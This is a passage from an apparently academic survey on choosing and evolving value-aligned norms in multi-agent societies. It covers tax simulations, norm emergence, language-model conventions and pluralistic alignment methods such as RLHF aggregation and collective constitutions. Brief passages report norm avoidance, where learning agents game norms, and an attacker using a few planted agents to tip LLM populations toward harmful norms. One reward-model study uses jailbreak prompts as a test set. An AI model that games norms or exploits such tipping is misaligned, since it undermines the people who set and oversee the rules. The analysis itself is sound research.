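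| n4: fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The values in each column should add up to the system's improvement over the starting society. They do for equality (0.61) and fairness (1.52), but the last column adds up to 0.83 instead of 0.88, so at least one of its entries is slightly wrong.

Inequality falls because the tax money is paid back in equal amounts. Redistribution still has a low Shapley value for equality in the first column, because the norm's baseline setting already pays equal shares. Montes and Sierra explain the low value by saying that collecting the taxes already narrows the distribution of wealth. This cannot be right for tax rates as similar as these, because a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged. A regulator who abolished redistribution because of its low Shapley value would lose nearly all the equality.

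A norm can also have a value of zero because its effects cancel out. In the system tuned for equality, adding a norm never lowers the alignment, but in the other two, a norm can raise it in some combinations and lower it in others.

### Five values held by different groups

Multiplying the scores for equality and fairness, or taking the lower of the two, treats them as measurements on a common scale. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging values by outcomes eventually commits a designer to treating values as commensurable. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that commitment by searching for a set of undominated norm systems instead of a single best one.

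They use nearly the same tax society but give its members different values. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest group wants a large share of all wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The second-poorest group has no value of its own.

Riad and colleagues compared four evolutionary algorithms, which differ mainly in how they rank candidates that trade one value against another. They ran each algorithm 30 times, first with equality and fairness only and then with all five values. Hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible outcomes the solutions dominate, so higher is better. IGD+ measures how far the solutions fall short of the best ones known, so lower is better.

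| Algorithm | Hypervolume, two values | IGD+, two values | Hypervolume, five values | IGD+, five values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.056 | 0.322 | 0.109 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.343 | 0.076 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.103 | 0.386 | 0.039 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 1.243 | 0.378 | 0.086 |

With two values, the first three are statistically tied and MOMBI2 fails almost completely. With five values, MOEA/DD does best, although MOMBI2 ties with it on hypervolume. A regulator who ran only one algorithm could therefore miss good norm systems without knowing it.

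The next table shows the solution that scores highest on each of the five values.

| Best for | Equality | Fairness | Richest group's share of wealth | Second-richest group's gain | Low tax for the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equality | 1.00 | 6.53 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| fairness | 0.76 | 7.00 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| richest group's share | −0.60 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| second-richest group's gain | −0.49 | 2.83 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
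| low tax for the poorest | −0.23 | 6.23 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The fairness scores only allow comparisons within the column, because the published formula cannot give a number above 1.

In the third solution, the richest fifth owns 99.9% of all wealth and the poorest fifth pays a tax of 98%. It is undominated because no other solution gives the richest group more. The search keeps the solutions that best serve each value on the list, even if that value is selfish. The decision-maker therefore has to judge which values belong on the list before the search, and choose among the remaining solutions after it. Riad and colleagues leave the final choice to the decision-maker's priorities. For instance, requiring at least 0.7 for equality would leave only the first two rows, and the first also gives the poorest group almost the lowest possible tax.

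### Simulated societies of language models

In recent work, language models play the members of the society, and the norms can be written rules instead of numbers. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six such agents in a grid world, where two teams gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the agent that has contributed least is eliminated. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' rules, and an evolutionary search kept the versions with the highest stability score:

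S = max(0, 0.5 · productivity + 0.3 · survival − 0.2 · conflict)

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "be helpful, harmless and honest" | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| evolved over 30 rounds | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules tell agents to deposit materials at once and to talk very little. Kumar and colleagues present the score as a measure of social welfare, but the whole gain over the first set of rules comes from productivity. Survival cannot exceed 33%, since the game eliminates four of the six agents whatever the rules. The evolved rules also had 30 rounds of feedback from the game, while the other two sets had none.

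In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model set tax rates for 100 simulated workers, also language models, with incomes and occupations based on US census data. The workers could respond to a tax by changing their hours. Social welfare was 93% higher under the model's rates than under actual US rates. It was 114% higher than under US rates when the researchers used a schedule they found by adjusting the planner's rates step by step, which they treat as a version of the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. In *TaxAgent* (2025), however, a language-model planner did better than the Saez formula, so the ranking seems to depend on the simulated society and how the researchers apply the formula.

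The planner did much better when it gave the workers time to adapt. It reached 90% of the best achievable welfare when it waited 128 steps between rate changes, but only 62% when it changed the rates every 8 steps. In a version with three agents and elections, two workers kept voting each other into power, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. *Internal vs. External* (2026) gives the agents a more direct say by letting them propose adding, changing or repealing rules, though they must justify each proposal.

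### Evasion and starting points

The agents in Montes and Sierra's tax society never react to the norms. Ten always evade and 190 always pay. Under the norms tuned for fairness, an honest member of the second-richest group pays 72% of their wealth in each round. An evader has a 45% chance of being caught and can't lose more than everything they own, so evading costs at most 45% of their wealth on average. Agents who could do this calculation would stop paying, and no fine could prevent it, because the tax rate is higher than the chance of being caught. The poorest group has room for only 40 agents, so if more than 40 evaded, fairness could no longer reach 1.

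High taxes also have no downside in this model. Nobody works less when taxes rise, and money grows by 5% only while it is in the common fund, so higher taxes make the society richer. In Karten and colleagues' model, workers can reduce their hours, but they cannot hide income.

The starting state can even reverse the ranking of two norms. In the example with two workers, suppose the one who earns 10 coins a month starts with 30 coins and the one who earns 20 starts with 10. Without a norm, both own 50 coins after two months, which gives an alignment with equality of 0.33. With pooling, they own 60 and 40, and the alignment is only 0.17, because pooling preserves the initial gap that unequal earnings happen to close. After a few more months without a norm, the higher earner would be well ahead.

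Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how many agents evade and how they make decisions, and they call their choice of ten evaders arbitrary. A regulator can test for this by tuning the norms on some starting states, then scoring them on others with different numbers of evaders and longer simulations. Letting some agents search for the most profitable way around each norm would also reveal loopholes before the norm takes effect.

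## Letting norms emerge among agents that hold values

The methods so far need somebody to list the candidate norms, score them and put the chosen ones in force. Many norms, such as the handshake, arise without anyone doing this. In norm emergence, agents interact repeatedly, learn from the results and gradually settle on the same behaviour.

### How drivers settle on one side of the road

In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau proposed a model in which each agent learns from encounters with many members of its society, instead of playing against one fixed opponent. *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, a follow-up by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, applies the model to drivers who have no traffic law. The table shows a driver's payoff from one encounter.

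| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 4 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | 4 |

Suppose 60% of drivers keep right. The average payoff is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 for keeping right and 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 for keeping left. Drivers who learn from their payoffs switch to keeping right, which raises its payoff for everyone else. Any small majority can grow in this way. Neither side is better in itself, and each won about half of the time in the simulations.

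The drivers see only their own encounters. Mukherjee and colleagues treat a norm as established when the average payoff reaches 3.5, which means drivers match in 90% of encounters. If each driver always kept to one side, about 95% of them would have to choose the same side to reach that rate.

The simulated society had 225 drivers on a grid. They settled on a norm sooner when they met only their four nearest neighbours than when they could meet anyone. This was surprising, since small neighbourhoods might have developed conflicting local norms. Mukherjee and colleagues explain the result by the greater influence that neighbours have on each other when they meet more often. They also added drivers who always drove on the right and never learned. One such driver made no difference, but two or more made the society settle on a norm sooner.

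This process can also produce a bad norm. Suppose two drivers who both keep left get a payoff of only 3 each, so that everyone would be better off if all kept right. A driver gets a higher payoff from keeping right only if over 44% of drivers already do it. Below that share, the society settles on keeping left, and a driver who switches alone only causes collisions.

Driving is an easy case because each driver benefits from following the norm once the others follow it. But a traveller gains by skipping a security queue whatever the other travellers do, so travellers need another reason to follow a norm against it, such as sanctions or concern for others. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) argue in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* that how agents react to each other's behaviour determines which norms emerge.

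### Agents that weigh other people's values

Unlike the driving game, *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) makes values part of how an agent chooses its actions. In its example, a phone app shares the location of Frank, a student who is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. Frank has promised to tell his mother Grace where he is, and he enjoys the recognition that sharing his location brings. Harold cares most about privacy and has forbidden Frank to share Harold's location publicly.

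For each person and value, the app calculates how much worse an action is than the best available one:

loss = weight × (best score − action's score) / (best score − worst score)

If all the actions score the same on a value, their loss on that value is 0. S is the sum of an action's losses and R is its largest single loss, so they correspond to p = 1 and p = ∞ in the aggregation of value systems. The app rescales both to run from 0 (best action) to 1 (worst action) and combines them as Q = kS + (1 − k)R, here with k = 0.5.

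| Share location with | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The app picks the lowest Q and tells only Grace. It would tell everyone if k were above 0.75.

Ajmeri and colleagues present R as a measure of fairness in the spirit of Rawls's maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. But R, like the p = ∞ formula of Lera-Leri and colleagues, depends on the largest single loss, not on anyone's total loss. Telling only Grace gives Frank a total loss of 5, more than either person loses under the other two options. A rule that minimised the largest total loss to any person would therefore reject this option.

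They compared the method with three simpler rules on 580 simulated users whose preferences came from a survey of 58 students. Fairness is the reciprocal of the gap between the best-off and worst-off users, so a higher score is better.

| Rule for sharing | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| follow the phone's owner | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
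| most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| follow the majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar beat the majority rule by only 2% on average experience but halved the worst loss. The most restrictive policy did worst on all three measures, probably because refusing to share also harms people who value recognition or want others to know where they are. In a society where most users cared little about privacy, the majority rule had a slightly higher average experience than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383), but its worst experience was still lower than Elessar's.

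The agents in this study take existing norms, such as Frank's promise, into account, and may break a norm that conflicts with another norm or with people's values. No new norm emerges in the study, and Ajmeri and colleagues leave open how norms would emerge in a society of such agents.

### Concern for others during a pandemic

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, in *Fleur*, build concern for others into the agents' rewards. An agent's reward from an encounter is

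own payoff × cos θ + partner's payoff × sin θ

where the angle θ expresses how it regards other agents. In the simulation, 40 agents meet in pairs during a pandemic and decide whether to wear a mask. If an infected agent meets a healthy one, its mask is worth 1 to the partner and nothing to itself, and leaving the mask off costs the partner 1. The table shows the infected agent's reward and the share of agents who wore masks in a society of each type.

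| Type of agent | θ | Reward with mask | Reward without mask | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altruistic | 90° | 1 | −1 | 69.7% |
| prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 70.3% |
| selfish | 0° | 0 | 0 | 65.1% |
| competitive | −45° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 54.1% |
| equal mix of all four | | | | 63.4% |

Agents also gained 0.5 for following their own preference for or against masks, and reacted to each other's choices with sanctions of up to 0.1. Prosocial agents complied more than selfish ones, but more of them acted against their own preference (32% versus 27%).

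All agents knew the mask norm from the start, so the study measures compliance with a given norm rather than what Tzeng and colleagues call norm emergence. Compliance is also an imperfect measure of success. When two healthy agents meet in this model, masks protect nobody, so an agent who dislikes masks does no harm by not wearing one. The sanctions do not consistently support the norm either, because two agents without masks give each other a reward of 0.1.

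### Learning norms under the maximin rule

In *Fleur*, the norm came from an authority. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) let the agents find norms themselves and build in only a principle for judging behaviour. Four agents gather berries, which they can eat or throw to each other. In one scenario, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments yield more than others.

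After every action, an agent checks whether the well-being of the worst-off agent has risen. It gives itself a reward of 0.4 if so, and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised that well-being but did something else. It records its behaviour as if-then rules, and a rule becomes a norm when 90% of the agents use it, which with four agents means all of them. In a typical norm, a healthy agent with some berries throws one to an agent that is badly off.

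The comparison society had the same kind of learning agents without the maximin rule. Agents in both societies received a reward of 0.5 for throwing berries to others. The maximin agents received less for eating and foraging so that they had no advantage in total rewards.

| Allotment scenario | Without maximin | With maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
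| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The lowest well-being rose, as expected, since agents earn a reward for raising it. Total well-being also rose, which is more informative because it means that helping the worst-off did not make the society worse off overall. However, the differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant. Well-being also counts the berries an agent is carrying, so part of the improvement may be food that nobody ate.

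Woodgate and colleagues build in a principle because common behaviour isn't necessarily right, and agents that only copy it may learn unfair norms. But somebody still has to choose the principle, and choosing maximin for the agents raises the same question as choosing p = ∞ for an aggregation. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) combine several principles instead, but acknowledge that these can conflict.

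### Conventions among language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models develop conventions without being told to. In each round, agents from a population of 24 met in random pairs, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a population. With all four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds.

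The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often, partly because some models already preferred certain letters. A preference could also appear only after the agents had interacted. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, they picked M about half the time in their first two encounters (50.8% and 48.7%), but 56.3% of the time in their third. From then on, M appeared in more successful encounters and became still more popular.

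The agents responded differently to two failures in a row depending on whether they had tried M or Q first. After failing to match with M and then with Q, an agent returned to M in 84.8% of cases. When the order was reversed, it returned to Q in only 45.1%. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents tested alone, with no history, show no preference. Testing single agents with invented histories would still reveal it, so developers could look for such biases before putting agents together.

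Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, who never change their choice, are needed to overturn a convention. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. In the population of 48 Llama 3 agents, 2% is a single agent. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. In a comparable experiment with people, the share needed was between 21% and 25%.

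*Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that the share needed also varies with population size, but levels off once the population is large enough. A test on a few dozen agents may therefore give the wrong share for a population of thousands.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with twelve open-weight models, and ten of them formed conventions. Of the nine models tested with committed agents, seven gave up their convention when these agents made up between 20% and 40% of the population, while the other two kept it even at 40%.

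Small changes in the instructions could decide whether a convention formed. Phi-3 agents stopped forming conventions when Bin Tareaf described their character in a table instead of a sentence, although the content was the same. Agents using a smaller version of Llama 3.1 formed a convention only when he described them as self-interested, and then they always did.

Critics of Ashery and colleagues have argued that models may only be reproducing experiments described in their training data. Bin Tareaf found that much of the agreement came from the models' shared preferences for certain names. When he showed each agent the names in a different order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that convention formation is robust but works differently than in humans. Both studies used small or older models, so a designer should measure the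 thresholds again for current ones.

### What shared behaviour reveals

A regulator trying to learn a society's values from the norms that emerge in it would find behaviour as ambiguous as it is when estimating one person's value system. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) simulates the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The study shows that proposers who weigh values and norms differently can make the same offers.

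One person may offer 40 of 100 coins because she values fairness, and another because most people offer 40. If the usual offer fell to 20, the first would probably keep offering 40 and the second would offer less. A regulator who saw only the original offers could not predict which of them would offer less.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar problem for language models. Researchers often treat convergence on one behaviour as proof of a norm, but different social processes can lead to similar results. The study therefore removes one process at a time from the simulated society, such as learning from others or choosing partners by reputation.

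### Emergence compared with central selection

| | Central selection | Emergence |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | candidate norms, their relations, their effects on values, and a consensus value system | each agent's own experience, plus other people's values or well-being if agents are to consider them |
| Who is accountable | the regulator, who can publish the list and the calculation | nobody in particular, though designers are responsible for the agents' rewards |
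| Response to change | somebody must update the data and solve the problem again | agents can adapt at once, but an established norm may persist |
| Soundness | guaranteed if the declared relations are correct | not guaranteed |
| Minorities | depends on p, the weights and any protections the regulator adds | depends on who meets whom and on how much agents care about others |
| Risk of a bad norm | wrong data, or a better norm missing from the list | early chance, hidden biases or a few committed agents |

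Agents have some incentive to avoid contradictory norms, because contradictions make coordination fail, but they have less reason to drop useless ones. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred norms by watching each other and complied with the ones they believed in. They came to share a stable set of norms without any punishment, but many of those norms served no function. Border officers who learned from each other could end up checking both IDs and passports, which a sound norm system would rule out.

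When norms emerge, a minority can keep its own only if it is fairly isolated. *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (2018) simulated two groups of 100 agents. When more than 20% of encounters were between the groups, both always adopted the same norm. Below that, they sometimes adopted different ones. A minority that mixes with everyone else therefore tends to lose its norm, even if it cares much more about it than the majority does. Payoffs like those in the driving game do not include differences in how much agents care unless the designer adds them.

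None of these studies tests central selection and emergence on the same task. Elessar is compared only with other ways of choosing an action, and the maximin agents only with agents that lack the rule. Claims that either approach produces better norms therefore rest on comparisons between different societies with different measures of success. A fair test could use the tax society of Montes and Sierra. One version would impose the tuned norms, and the other would let agents settle on contributions and sanctions themselves. Agents in both versions should be able to evade payment, and researchers should score both versions on the same values.

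### Mixed designs

A designer can also set some norms and leave the rest to the agents. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls this the hybrid approach, in which a system starts with given norms and agents adapt them or develop more. At the border, the regulator could select the document and security checks by optimisation and let travellers settle who may go ahead in the queue when a flight is about to leave. A mistake about queues does little harm and is easy to correct, which may not be true of a missing security check.

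A designer who sets incentives rather than norms gives the agents more freedom. Woodgate and colleagues, for example, reward their agents for throwing berries and for helping the worst-off, but let them work out the norms themselves. The designer does not have to list the candidate norms in advance, but has less control over which ones emerge.

The designer can also add a few agents that promote a particular norm. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), such "norm entrepreneurs" among language-model agents strongly influenced norms about what agents usually do. An attacker could promote a harmful norm the same way, and would need very few agents if the tipping point is as low as 2%. A designer who relies on emergence should therefore limit who can add agents and protect the most important norms from being overturned this way.

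*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines learning with supervision. Alcaraz argues that explicit norms are easier to explain and reason about but work poorly in large, uncertain environments, while learning adapts well but makes it hard to know what the agent has learned. In his design, agents learn by trial and error while advisors representing different stakeholders debate whether a norm applies in a given situation. This creates a new risk that agents learn to game the norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For instance, if travellers with an urgent flight may skip the queue, an agent might learn to book late on purpose.

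Norms can also emerge first, with the regulator choosing among them afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues note that traffic rules have often begun as informal conventions and later become law. A regulator could add the norms that travellers and officers already follow to the candidate list, check which ones conflict, and select a sound system that serves the consensus value system. This would take some power away from whoever draws up the list. The regulator would still have to judge each norm by its effects on values, since a norm can become common through chance or pressure from a few agents.

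## What these methods offer pluralistic alignment of AI systems

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people with different moral beliefs. Developers of a language model that answers questions for millions of people face the regulator's problem on a larger scale, because users disagree about what the model should say and do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that developers cannot solve this problem by finding the true moral theory and building it into machines. Even if they found it, they probably could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone, so they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel concluded that developers need to find principles that people can accept as fair despite their different moral beliefs.

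Gabriel discusses three sources of fair principles. The first is existing agreement on principles, such as human rights, that most people endorse for different reasons. The second is what people would choose without knowing their own beliefs and position in society. The third is voting or adding up people's views. Combining value systems belongs to the third approach, and Gabriel doubts that adding up views is enough. People's preferences are often inconsistent, Arrow's theorem and similar results limit every rule for combining them, and maximising satisfied preferences ignores who gains and who loses. A regulator can partly address the last objection by raising p or setting a minimum for each value. But Gabriel also warns that a whole society can be morally mistaken, and a consensus computed from its members' values would contain the same mistake.

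### Three targets and a consensus

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. The three residents who judged a passport check can illustrate them. Carla supports the check for safety, David thinks it makes the border less safe, and Eva cares more about free movement. Suppose they are the whole population, and someone asks a model whether the country should introduce the check.

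| Target | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | gives all the reasonable answers | presents all three views |
| steerable pluralism | answers faithfully from a specified perspective | "no" if set to Eva's values |
| distributional pluralism | gives each answer as often as the population does | "yes" one time in three |
| consensus value system (p = 1 or 2) | applies the combined values | always "yes" |

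The consensus matches none of the three targets. A steerable model could adopt the consensus as one perspective, but it must also be able to adopt Eva's.

For pluralistic alignment, the individual value systems are more useful than the consensus because they record which answers people would give, why, and how many would give each one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the reasonable answers by surveying people, grouping similar replies and dropping those with too little support. They warn that presenting every view as equal can create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

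Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether alignment training makes models less representative. They compared the distribution of models' answers to survey questions with that of people's answers, using a distance that is 0 if the two are identical. On a global opinion survey, the distance from Americans' answers rose after alignment training from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for LLaMA2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. These results show that training can narrow the range of answers, but the models are old, so the size of the effect may be different today.

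Value aggregation most resembles another proposal in the roadmap, a benchmark based on a jury. Each juror i gives a reply a utility jᵢ, and a welfare function combines the n utilities:

w = ( (1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

This is the mean at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the lowest utility as α grows. Suppose three jurors give reply A utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and reply B utilities of 6, 6 and 4.

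| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | **6.33** | 4.33 | 1 |
| Reply B | 5.33 | **5.24** | **4** |

The parameter α plays a similar role to p, but the formula measures what each person gains from a reply, so the labels "utilitarian" and "Rawlsian" fit it better than they fit a distance from a consensus. However, the formula requires utilities that can be compared between people, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people's reported ratings may not be comparable.

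### Preference training already aggregates

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards replies with high scores. The reward model's input does not identify who made each comparison, so its scores merge the views of people who disagree. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) notes that RLHF may encode a consensus value system instead of supporting different institutions' values.

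In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identify the rule this merging follows. A reward model usually links scores to choices by the same exponential formula that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use for experts' comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the learned scores rank the replies by Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against all the replies, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

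Take the five residents who ranked safety, free movement and privacy, and suppose they compare three replies that each stress one of these values.

| Reply stresses | Wins against safety | Wins against free movement | Wins against privacy | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| free movement | 40% | – | 100% | 0.63 |
| privacy | 40% | 0% | – | 0.30 |

The reply about free movement gets the highest score, although three of the five residents prefer the one about safety. The mean rank positions gave the same order, as they always do. Under these conditions, preference training ranks replies the same way that aggregation with p = 2 ranks values by position. It is also just as sensitive to irrelevant options. Without the reply about privacy, the reply about safety would have scored highest.

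Explicit aggregation therefore does not automatically produce a better result than RLHF. Its advantage is that people can see the rule, object to it and calculate what another rule would have chosen.

The hidden rule can do harm. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant would raise average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but replies that mention it would lose 80% of comparisons with replies that don't.

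Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that people's comparisons of replies alone cannot always show which reply has the highest average utility, because they do not record how much is at stake for each person. No algorithm can fully make up for this missing information. People's rankings of values also lack it, so methods that start from those rankings have the same limitation.

One proposed reward model learns a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that people disagree or judge by different standards. The test data combined ratings of helpfulness from some raters with ratings of harmlessness from others, without labels showing which was which. One version of the model attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the mixed data, compared with 11% in the helpfulness data alone.

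The ranges also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of such prompts. The best new version did so for only 13.4% when it judged each reply by the low end of its range, though it was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66.2% instead of 68.2%). When it used average scores, the same version preferred the harmful reply for 32.1% of prompts, more than the ordinary model, so detecting disagreement is useful only if the developer also decides how to act on it.

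### Written principles as a norm system

Developers can also train a model to follow a constitution, a written list of principles. Each principle works as a norm for the model, so choosing the principles is a form of norm selection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list much more easily than the choices of the workers who compare replies for RLHF.

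In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Removing duplicates and unsuitable statements left 275.

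A program used the participants' votes to divide them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by taking the estimated probability that a member of each group agrees with it and multiplying the two probabilities.

| Statement | Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 70% | 87% | 0.68 |
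| B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

In this invented example, only B would pass the effective threshold of 0.723, although A has slightly more support overall. The product gives the smaller group considerable power to block a statement, even though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the collective process as a kind of majority rule. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group does not get this protection. The result also depends on the number of groups, since a statement with 90% agreement in every group scores 0.81 and passes with two groups, but scores 0.66 and fails with four.

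The researchers set the threshold to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as the standard one that Anthropic used for its Claude models, so that the existing training method would work.

They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, and did as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. These results show that public input need not make a model less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

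Unlike value-aligned norm selection, this process has people vote directly on the norms. Nobody has to estimate value systems or promotion degrees, and the separate averaging that misrepresented Carla, David and Eva cannot occur. But the votes give no guidance in a situation that no statement covers, whereas a value system can at least suggest an answer. The selected statements can also conflict, even when agreement on each is high. For example, most people might want a chatbot to be as helpful as possible and also to avoid all harm, but a user's request can make it impossible to do both.

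A constitution therefore needs a way to settle conflicts between its principles. It can rank them in a strict order, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Gabriel cites. Under those laws, a robot must obey people unless this would harm a human, and may protect itself only if neither duty forbids it. A constitution can also weight its principles, sometimes by accident through repetition. The standard constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. Huang and colleagues merged similar public statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. They also considered using the more popular principles more often in training, which would have turned the public's votes into explicit weights.

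Even a well-chosen list may have little effect if the model applies it inconsistently. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, the model detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers paraphrased each scenario in five ways and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Paraphrasing alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three tasks. They conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three dilemmas in which both actions are defensible don't support so broad a conclusion, but they do show that a developer should test a norm under many wordings before relying on it.

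### Steering a model towards values

Values can also guide a model after training. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model scores each candidate reply on attributes such as care and authority, and the program picks the reply whose scores are closest to a target. A consensus value system could supply the target, but its weights would first have to be converted, because they represent how much each value matters, whereas the target sets how much of each value a reply should express. For example, if the target were 0.6 for care and 0.4 for authority, a reply with exactly these scores would beat one with 0.9 and 0.5, although the second serves both values better.

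Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steer the model from the inside. Their pool contains 31 values, including Schwartz's ten. For each question, a second model picks the six most relevant. VISPA then generates one comment for each value by shifting the model's internal activations h in a direction v associated with that value:

h′ = h + λv

where λ sets the strength. To produce the final output, the model summarises all the comments (Overton), uses the one that fits a requested value (steerable) or combines the answer distributions behind them (distributional). The table shows results for LLaMA2-13B on general questions. ModPlural combines several specialised models, and Ethos prompts one model to play different characters.

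| Method | Share of relevant values covered (Overton) | Accuracy (steerable) | Distance from people's answers (distributional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModPlural | 22.2% | 34.5% | 0.56 |
| Ethos | 30.0% | **37.7%** | 0.38 |
| VISPA | **30.3%** | 37.3% | **0.23** |

VISPA's clear gain is in matching the distribution of human answers. On health questions, it covered the most values with five of seven models, while Ethos did better with the other two. VISPA's coverage never exceeded 44%, so most of the relevant values were missing. VISPA also selects values by their relevance to the question, not by how many people hold them. Estimated value systems could supply that information.

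VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues' system, adds levels of strength to the instructions. A user can ask a model to value something strongly (+2) or slightly (+1), or to reject it slightly (−1) or strongly (−2). Among ten models, Grok-4 and Gemma-3 responded strongly, while the responses of Claude 4 and Phi-4 hardly changed, especially when the models were told to reject values such as benevolence.

A consensus usually contains several values with different weights, and the models handled such combinations poorly. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once, the one set to +2 dominated. Negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it, and a value in tension with the dominant one could fall even when its own setting was positive. A developer who enters a balanced consensus may therefore get something closer to a strict ranking with one value on top.

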